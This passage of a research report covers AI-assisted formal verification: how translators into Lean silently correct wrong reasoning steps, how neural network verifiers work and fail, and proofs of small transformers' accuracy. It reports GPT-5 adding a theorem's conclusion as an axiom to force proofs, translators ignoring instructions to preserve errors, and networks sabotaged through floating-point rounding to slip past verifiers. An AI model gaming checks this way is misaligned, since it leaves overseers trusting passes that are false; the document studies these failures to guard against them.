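The true rate of unfaithfulness can be higher than the measured rate, because the test misses semantic drift and the prover leaves some statements undecided. A weak prover can only lower the measured rate. Treating that rate as a lower bound assumes that the original steps are valid and the broken ones invalid, but leaving out every doubtful broken step changed no result by more than 0.01.

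The combined figure can rank a safer translator below a riskier one. A translator that failed on 50 of the 200 inputs and made no other mistakes would score 0.25, worse than 0.22. But it would be much safer for checking reasoning, because a failed translation only leaves a step unverified, whereas a silent correction lets a wrong step pass.

### How an error disappears

Cornish and colleagues give examples of broken steps that ended up as provable statements:

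| Broken step | Translator | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | 2 × 54 = 108 |
| The line segment is 12 units long (the correct length is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | The same equation, with n a natural number |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45) | Kimina | The same claim, with x a natural number |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | The equation follows if one assumes the equation |

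Only StepFun's translation replaced the wrong number with the right one. The statement 12 = 12 keeps the wrong number but omits the geometry that makes it wrong.

In the two examples with natural numbers, the formula looks almost identical to the step, but the type is wrong. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so both sides of Qwen Plus's equation are 0 for every n. Kimina's statement assumes 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number x satisfies, so any conclusion follows from it, including 51. When Kimina translated the correct version of this step, with 45, it correctly made x a real number.

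Testing whether the assumptions contradict each other, as VeriCoT does, would expose Kimina's mistake. It would not help with the other four, whose assumptions are consistent or absent.

Error induction often comes from a missing assumption. In one valid step, a, b and c were the three solutions of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0, so a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Another translator, Herald, kept abc = 1 as an assumption but left out the equation. The prover refuted the resulting statement with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

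### Better translators can hide more errors

Four of the eight translators, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, are fairly small models trained specifically to write Lean statements. All four often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best at translating valid steps, with the lowest false negative rate overall, and was the only one of the four to fail on fewer than 10% of inputs in the three harder problem sets. On those sets it also had the highest rate of silent correction. Its combined lower bound was still the best of the four, followed by StepFun's, with Kimina's and Herald's well behind.

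The other four translators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, were general-purpose models and had lower rates of silent correction than the specialized ones. Claude and Gemini had better lower bounds than Goedel on every set of problems. All four general-purpose models are much larger than the specialized ones, and their prompt told them not to correct mathematical errors and included an example of a false sum translated exactly as written. The instruction may explain part of their advantage, though the examples from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus show that they did not always follow it.

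The researchers also broke the steps with cruder, fixed rules that changed a number or swapped a plus for a minus. On the three harder sets, the share of broken steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Cornish and colleagues suggest that cruder errors are easier for a strong model to notice and repair. Part of the increase may also arise because the rules sometimes leave a statement true, as when they change "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

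A likely reason for silent correction is that developers train these systems to produce *provable* Lean statements. This helps someone who wants to prove a theorem but has made a typing error in it. When the goal is to check reasoning, however, silent correction hides the errors that the check is meant to find. The system turns a wrong step into a correct statement, the kernel correctly verifies that statement, and the user sees a pass next to the original false claim.

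The average rate of unfaithful translation can be misleading, because the rate may be much higher for incorrect steps. In the *LeanSide* study of students' proofs, experts compared 1,155 steps with their Lean translations and found 40 unfaithful translations (3.5%). Translations were unfaithful for 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%), compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (1.7%).

Lean's type checking caused many of these corrections. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions do not match. A faithful translation of that step does not compile. LeanSide sends compiler errors back to its language model, which revises the statement until it compiles, and the easiest fix is to add the missing transpose. The model made such corrections even though its prompt told it to preserve the student's mistakes.

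### Do models exploit the gap?

The problem is harder in ordinary prose than in mathematics, because there is no standard library of definitions. A model translating a story about a company's employees has to invent its own predicates and write every premise as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the same model also has to find the proof, it could choose axioms that make the proof easier.

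In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. They gave the models 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion to be judged true, false or uncertain, and ran each condition three times. They defined gaming as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful one would not. This definition does not require intent to cheat.

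In the simplest condition, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in a single pass and chose its own answer. It answered "uncertain" when it found no proof, and 94% to 98% of its "true" and "false" answers were correct. In another condition, the researchers asked the model to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

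The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed 124 wrong answers from these single-pass conditions and judged the translation faithful in 95. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 errors made with it involved unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the 75 made without it. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming, though their methods could have missed cases that left no visible sign.

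The researchers then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it received these along with the original English text and had to prove the theorem without changing it or the axioms. GPT-5 still added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analyzed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. It tended to add axioms after earlier proof attempts had failed.

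DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its mistakes were in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. No axiom linked Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". It had written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, found no proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but its final answer was "uncertain", so not all of the 107 cases are attempts to pass off a bad proof.

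A program can easily detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. Developers could also prevent them by having ordinary software insert the model's proof into a file that the model cannot otherwise edit. Neither measure works against DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, since the axioms were wrong from the start and there was nothing to compare them with. The judging model missed both the Olympics example and one in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

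### Scoring the translation

A proof assistant cannot check whether a translation is faithful, so one remedy is to have a language model do it. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first wrong step in a written proof and uses Lean results only when the translation seems faithful.

The system first breaks each step into smaller inferences. This prevents a powerful prover from skipping over an error. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, the prover might show directly that a entails c, even though the inference from a to b is wrong. A language model picks out the suspicious inferences and states what each one needs to establish, and the system translates that into Lean. A semantic checker, also based on a language model, then scores the translation:

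S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, C measures how well it preserves the conclusion, and H is an overall score for features such as the direction of the implication and the identity of the objects. All three range from 0 to 1. For example, if the translation drops one of three premises, P is 0.67, and with C at 1 and H at 0.9, the score is about 0.73. Because P and C are multiplied, a translation that loses the conclusion entirely scores zero even if it preserves every premise. If the score is too low, the system revises the statement and tries again. Only a statement that passes goes to the prover, which tries to prove or refute it.

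Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly judged 81.43% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. A correct judgment meant identifying the first wrong step or recognizing that there was none. On 200 university-level proofs, accuracy was 84.5% with FaithSieve and 75.0% with GPT-5.4 alone.

This gain depended on the filter on translations. When Wang and colleagues relaxed it, accuracy on the olympiad set fell to 70.86%, below the 73.43% the system achieved with no formal evidence, so the Lean results appear to have reduced accuracy under the looser filter.

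FaithSieve's gain over direct judging came from raising fewer false alarms, which fell from 33 to 14 on the olympiad set, and from locating errors more precisely. It did not catch more bad proofs. On the olympiad set, both methods accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs, and on the university set, FaithSieve accepted 6 of 70 and direct judging 4. FaithSieve also used about 137 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

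The filter is also unreliable on its own. Two human experts reviewed 135 translations and found 20 of them unfaithful. The filter had accepted 13 of those 20 and rejected 10 of the 115 faithful ones. Of the translations it accepted, 11% were unfaithful, only slightly less than the 15% in the whole sample. Twenty unfaithful statements is a small sample for estimating an error rate, but six of the 13 that the filter accepted were vacuous or trivial, and such statements are easy to prove.

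Lean proves the formal statement, but the link from that statement to the English step depends on a model's score, so the combined result is not a proof about the written step. Zhang and colleagues require two judges from different model families to agree, which should reduce errors peculiar to one model. Agreement still doesn't prove that the statement matches the step, because both models may make the same mistake.

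*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, uses a formal tool for part of the comparison. The method translates a sentence into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The equivalence check can be a proof, but it compares the formulas with each other, not with the original sentence. If the first translation corrects 2 × 54 = 118 to 2 × 54 = 108, the English version and the second formula will also contain 108, so the formulas will agree and the correction will go unnoticed.

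### Asking people to read it

LeanSide also translates its formal statements back into English, but shows the result to the student who wrote the step. The model that translates them back is given only the Lean code and its error messages. If it were also given the student's proof, it might repeat the student's words and hide a mistranslation.

This worked fairly well in sessions with 23 linear algebra students, none of whom could write Lean proofs. They agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. Silent corrections helped in 11 revisions, where students found their own mistake because the English version differed from what they had written. When students missed an unfaithful translation, it was usually because the system had marked the step as verified and they were concentrating on the steps with error messages.

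Experts can read the Lean statement itself, but they make mistakes too. ProofNet is a widely used collection of textbook problems with Lean versions that researchers treat as the correct answers. *Ground False* audited 367 of the Lean versions and found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false, 56% in total.

Reading a formal statement can also take enormous work, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to understand its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and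 the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

The post argues that the best evidence of that statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem so intricate that a mistake in a definition would probably make it false. A proof is much weaker evidence that a single reasoning step was translated correctly, because a mistranslated step may be as easy to prove as 12 = 12.

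## What can be proved about every input to a small neural network?

A neural network is already a mathematical function, so it needs no translation from English into logic. The person verifying it still has to state a property, usually that for every input x in a region D, the output f(x) lies in a safe set S.

### Three kinds of property

**Local robustness** means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt, Girard-Satabin et al., 2025) traces interest in this property to the discovery that even very accurate image networks lack it. Changing a picture in ways no person would notice can change the label the network gives it.

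Suppose a network gives each possible label i a score fᵢ(x) and chooses the label with the highest score. If it gives the picture x* the label c, it is robust within ε when:

for every x with |xⱼ − x*ⱼ| ≤ ε at each pixel j, and for every label i: f_c(x) − fᵢ(x) ≥ 0

The verifier therefore has to show that none of these differences can fall below zero.

**An output range** property limits the output whenever each input lies between two given values:

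for every x with lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each j: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied the annual verification contest, VNN-COMP, with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within certain ranges.

**Monotonicity** means that a larger input never produces a smaller output:

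for every x and x′ in D: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Databases use networks to estimate how many records match a query, and those estimates should have this property. Checking it requires comparing two runs of the same network, which the contest's original specification language could not express directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a new version can.

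### Bounds and case splits in a tiny network

A ReLU unit computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The following network has two of them, and its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 1. A person can see that this is true because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, but a verifier has to derive it from the network's arithmetic.

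Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that is certain to contain each value. The simplest version uses intervals:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1].
3. Their sum y lies in [0, 2].

This result is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, both h₁ and h₂ would have to be 1, which would require x₁ to exceed x₂ and x₂ to exceed x₁. The intervals lose this information because they treat the two units as independent. At this point the verifier can only return "unknown".

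Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each one. Here it can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. So y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. So y ≤ 1.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so this proves the property. If the bounds had still been too loose in one case, the verifier would have split that case again. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample.

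The best current tools use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. When z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. Similarly, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1 without any split.

Linear bounds are not always enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that the leading tool proved on a set of malware-detection problems, but only 54 of 139 on the aircraft networks described below.

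### Why the number of cases can double

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Fixing the sign of that input gives two cases, and the unit is linear in each. Each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The actual number is often much smaller. In the example, two undecided units could require four cases, but one comparison settled both. A unit also needs no split if bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative in the region. Shrinking the region tends to leave fewer units undecided, so the difficulty depends on the question as well as the network.

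A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a unit. The tool PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU units on larger ones. Halving the range of one input narrows the problem considerably when there are five inputs, but usually does little when the inputs are thousands of pixels.

No known method avoids the explosion in every case, and one of the contest's benchmarks illustrates why. For this benchmark, Edoardo Manino encoded logical formulas with true-or-false variables, each as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. A network has an input that breaks the property exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such formula, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

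### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Ordinary solvers can encode a ReLU network as linear equations plus a "positive or negative" choice for each unit. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the linear equations are easy to solve. However, the choices make the search grow exponentially.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) extended a standard method for linear problems to handle ReLU units directly. Its solver first satisfies the linear constraints and deals with the ReLU units only as needed. To look for a violation of y ≤ 1 in the small example, it might start with h₁ = h₂ = 1, find that these values are inconsistent with the inputs, and try to repair them. It splits a unit into cases only when repairs do not resolve the inconsistency. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to study robustness, notes that this often lets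 the solver safely ignore many of the units. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Each network's five outputs are scores for different advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property might be that a network never advises "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

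The standard set has ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

A tool can solve a problem either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 fail, so it is misleading to say that researchers have "verified ACAS Xu" without naming the properties and networks. The 2026 contest also included 50 monotonicity problems about these networks, and the tools found counterexamples to all 50. A violated property does not by itself mean that two aircraft would collide, since that depends on the whole flight loop.

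### Current tools and results

The Reluplex team later developed Marabou, a broader framework for analyzing networks. Marabou's developers contributed a benchmark to the contest, but the tool is not in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The α refers to a method that adjusts the bounding lines to make them as tight as possible, and the β to one that builds each case's assumptions into the bounds.

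In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. On the main set of problems, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and a main set of 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of those problems, Vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. The two sets of problems differ, so these results do not measure progress between the years.

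Some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN were:

| Networks | Numerical settings | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller, stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Photo classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet16, a photo classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

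A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all of its problems. The choice of problems explains much of this. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behavior fixed. The transformer and 100-label benchmarks deliberately exclude problems that simple linear bounds could solve. A solved share of 80% therefore applies to a selection of hard problems, not to all questions about such a network.

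Vibecheck took second place and had no wrong answers on the main set. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so AI systems can help produce competitive verifiers. But nobody has proved that the code of Vibecheck, or of most of its rivals, is correct.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2026 report lists 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new entrant, had 955 after a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

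These counts include two kinds of error. A tool may report that a property fails without supplying a valid counterexample, which is easy to detect by running the network. It may also report that a property holds when it does not. This second error is much more dangerous and can be detected only by finding a counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and no tool in the contest found one, so a program that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200 out of 200. ACT's ten incorrect results on other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

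To expose such errors, the α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a benchmark that includes problems with counterexamples planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave incorrect results on eight of the benchmark's 60 problems. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result on the main set was also on this benchmark.

A more thorough remedy would be for the verifier to produce a proof of each "holds" answer that a separate, simpler program could check. The contest's organizers call requiring such proofs a long-term goal. For now, a "holds" answer generally depends on the verifier's code being correct, so that code belongs in the trusted base.

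### What a robustness proof leaves out

A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same for all nearby inputs, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. A network that labeled every picture "cat" would be robust for every input. If a network classifies a picture of a seven as a one, a robustness proof around that picture shows only that it also classifies every nearby picture as a one.

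For this reason, researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the original answer is correct and a verifier has proved it robust. Konstantin Kaulen calculated this for networks trained to be easy to verify, using small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10:

| Allowed change per color value | Network | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
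|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger region mislabeled more than 40% of the unaltered photographs. Their guarantees cover larger changes but apply to far fewer correct answers. The results for the smaller region also show that low certified accuracy may partly reflect the verifier's limits. The verifier proved fewer answers robust for the wide network than for the standard one, but many of the wide network's unresolved cases may be robust too.

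High accuracy does not imply robustness either. Three traffic-sign networks in the contest correctly identified between 82% and 96% of German signs. The contest included 45 robustness problems about these networks. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the properties.

A proof may also cover only changes much smaller than those that matter in practice. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognizes objects in a room when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. Of its 100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 93 and found counterexamples to six. These proofs don't show that the network would still recognize the objects if a robot moved its camera by a centimeter.

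Even describing the right region can be hard. Another contest benchmark, safeNLP, uses networks that recognize certain kinds of sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the network classifies. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and used the smallest box containing all their lists as the region. A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not show that the next user's rewording will fall inside it. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems and found that 662 of the properties fail.

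Some proofs cover much larger regions. One set of control problems requires a property to hold for every state in the system's bounded state space. Such a proof does not depend on a particular example, but it still depends on the mathematical description of how the system moves.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer usually uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds the result of each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

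Rounding can affect both the verifier and the network. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that ignoring rounding errors can lead to false guarantees. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

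A verifier may account for all of its own rounding errors and still give guarantees that are wrong for the network as it actually runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees are correct for the real-number network, and practically sound if they are correct for the running network. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even when the calculation is just a sum of constants.

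Researchers demonstrated this by adding a unit that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a digit-reading network. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers and 0 with 32-bit numbers. They connected the unit so that a 0 would make the network give wrong answers. The network's accuracy was 98.11% with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. A verifier using 64-bit numbers checks only the version that works. Its proof is correct for the real-number network, where the result is also 1, but gives no useful guarantee about the 32-bit one.

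The outputs of other versions of the network changed with the order in which numbers were added, which can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many pictures the computer processes together. On a GPU, one version was 0.11% accurate when pictures were processed one at a time and 98.11% accurate when they were processed in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on their altered networks. All ten detected the hidden behavior in the network that reacted to batch size, because their bounds happened to cover it, but they all missed it in two others, one that reacted to precision and one that reacted to rare orders of addition. The evidence is strongest for the precision attack, because the network that reacted to rare orders of addition did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

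These are cases of sabotage, so they do not show how often an ordinary network would break its guarantee. They matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. But smaller discrepancies occur without sabotage. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another.

The organizers therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth. More counterexamples qualified under the second rule, so more of the tools' "holds" answers counted as incorrect. Incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from none to 19 for a tool called NNV, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which does not claim to be sound.

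Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference run used to decide these cases uses floating-point arithmetic, so its result can differ from the exact real-number result.

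### Proposed repairs

One solution is to fix the running network's precision, rounding rule and order of operations so that a verifier can follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds calculated this way contain the actual output of the sums they studied. But the guarantee no longer applies if a new processor, a library update or a different batch size changes the calculation.

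A verifier could allow for rounding conservatively instead of modeling it exactly, an alternative Jia and Rinard consider acceptable. For example, it could require the correct label's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. This would tolerate some differences between machines, but only if the error limit covers every order in which they might do the calculations. It would also reject some safe networks. Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a set number of digits after the point, could make the limit easier to establish.

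It is also possible to verify the program that implements the network instead of its mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a set of 912 pieces of code for testing verifiers that do this, ranging from single units to whole networks. Each is a C file that includes the network, the property and the libraries it needs. The researchers established in advance whether each one is safe, so users can detect a verifier's false "safe" verdicts without needing another tool to find a counterexample.

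## Can a proof show how accurately a small transformer does its task?

A local robustness proof covers only inputs close to one given input. A stronger result would be a lower bound on accuracy, such as a theorem that a particular trained network answers correctly on at least 95% of all its possible inputs. Such a theorem requires a task with an exactly defined right answer for every input. Simple arithmetic meets this requirement, but most of what people use AI for does not.

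Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds of this kind for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their theorems have the form

average of f(t) over all inputs t ≥ b

where f(t) is 1 if the network's answer to t is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program calculates the bound b from the network's weights (its numerical settings). The aim is to find a high b with much less work than running the network on every input.

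### The task and the network

The network receives a sequence of K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues mostly used K = 4. They trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting points, showing each one less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

A transformer represents each item of its input as a list of numbers, and moves information between positions by a mechanism called attention. These networks have one layer of attention, no ReLU units and about 8,300 weights. The answer comes from the last position, which works as follows:

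1. It gives each of the four input numbers an attention score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The network averages the information from the four positions, weighted by these shares.
4. It adds a contribution that comes straight from the last number, the "direct path".
5. The result is a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the highest score wins.

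### Running every input

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers and inputs of length K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Checking them all takes about a minute, Jason Gross said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). But each further position multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so five positions give about 1.1 billion inputs and 20 give about 10³⁶. Gross and colleagues estimate that this brute-force proof would need 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations for K = 20, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

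Testing only some of the inputs also gives a guarantee. If the network is right on half of all possible inputs, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever it does on the rest. A proof based on an understanding of the network has to guarantee a higher accuracy than this for the same amount of computation.

### Shorter proofs from the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. In these networks, the procedure is to give the most attention to the largest number and then copy it. Raising an input number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 23, 22, 20, the number 23 would therefore get about 75% of the attention, 22 about 22%, and each 20 about 2%. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is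 that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

This description is approximate, so it proves nothing by itself. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the result is a valid lower bound for *any* weights of this design. The bound holds even if the description does not fit the weights, though it would then be poor. When Filan interviewed Gross in March 2025, the argument was still on pen and paper, although Gross said that a proof assistant could check it. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

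The first shortcut reduces each sequence to simpler ones. In 5, 12, 40, 20, the largest number is 40 and the last is 20. A simplified version keeps both and fills the other positions with at most one further number from the sequence, as in 5, 5, 40, 20 or 12, 12, 40, 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all the simplified versions, it is right on the original. This is roughly because attention takes an average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 cannot pull the result further from 40 than the worse of the two would alone. The program therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144, and it assumes the least favorable order.

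This "cubic" proof shows that, on average, the networks are right on at least 95.3% of inputs. It uses about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force. By those estimates, running the network on only a handful of inputs would take as many operations as the proof.

The same strategy works for longer sequences. The average proved bound was 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, and the calculation took less than two minutes. For K = 20, no computer could run the brute-force proof.

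### Length against tightness

Still shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers. Attention depends little on the last number and rises steadily with the size of the others, so the program can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst of them. The results for K = 4 were:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
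| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without a trick for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with a shortcut for the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same shortcut, with a cruder limit on its error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Every row uses the same networks, which are almost always right. The lower figures reflect inputs that the network answers correctly but the proof cannot certify. In the last row, the proof certifies fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs.

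Rewriting a sum before bounding it shows how a fact about the mechanism can improve the bound. Suppose a score is the sum of −y and a second term, which equals y plus a small amount between 0 and 0.1 that depends on z, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is never negative. A program that saves time by minimizing each term separately gets −10 and 0, so its lower bound is −10. If it first averages the second term over z for each value of y and moves that average into the first term, the y's cancel and the bound rises to 0. This rewriting is always valid, but it helps only if the second term depends mostly on y, which is the kind of fact that interpretability research can find.

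Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the description more closely. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, because they also compressed the network more and lost more detail. A bound is therefore weak evidence of an explanation's quality unless one also knows the length of the proof.

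Ordinary testing takes less work if the goal is only to estimate average accuracy. A test on 10,000 random inputs would usually estimate these networks' accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, far closer than the 95.3% bound. The proof adds certainty about every input in the cases it certifies, but it doesn't rule out errors on the remaining 4.7%, about 790,000 inputs. Filan pointed out that someone worried about rare disasters would care more about the worst cases than the average. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound each one, so the same method can give dangerous cases more weight, though the bounds might be much worse.

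### Small residues that add up

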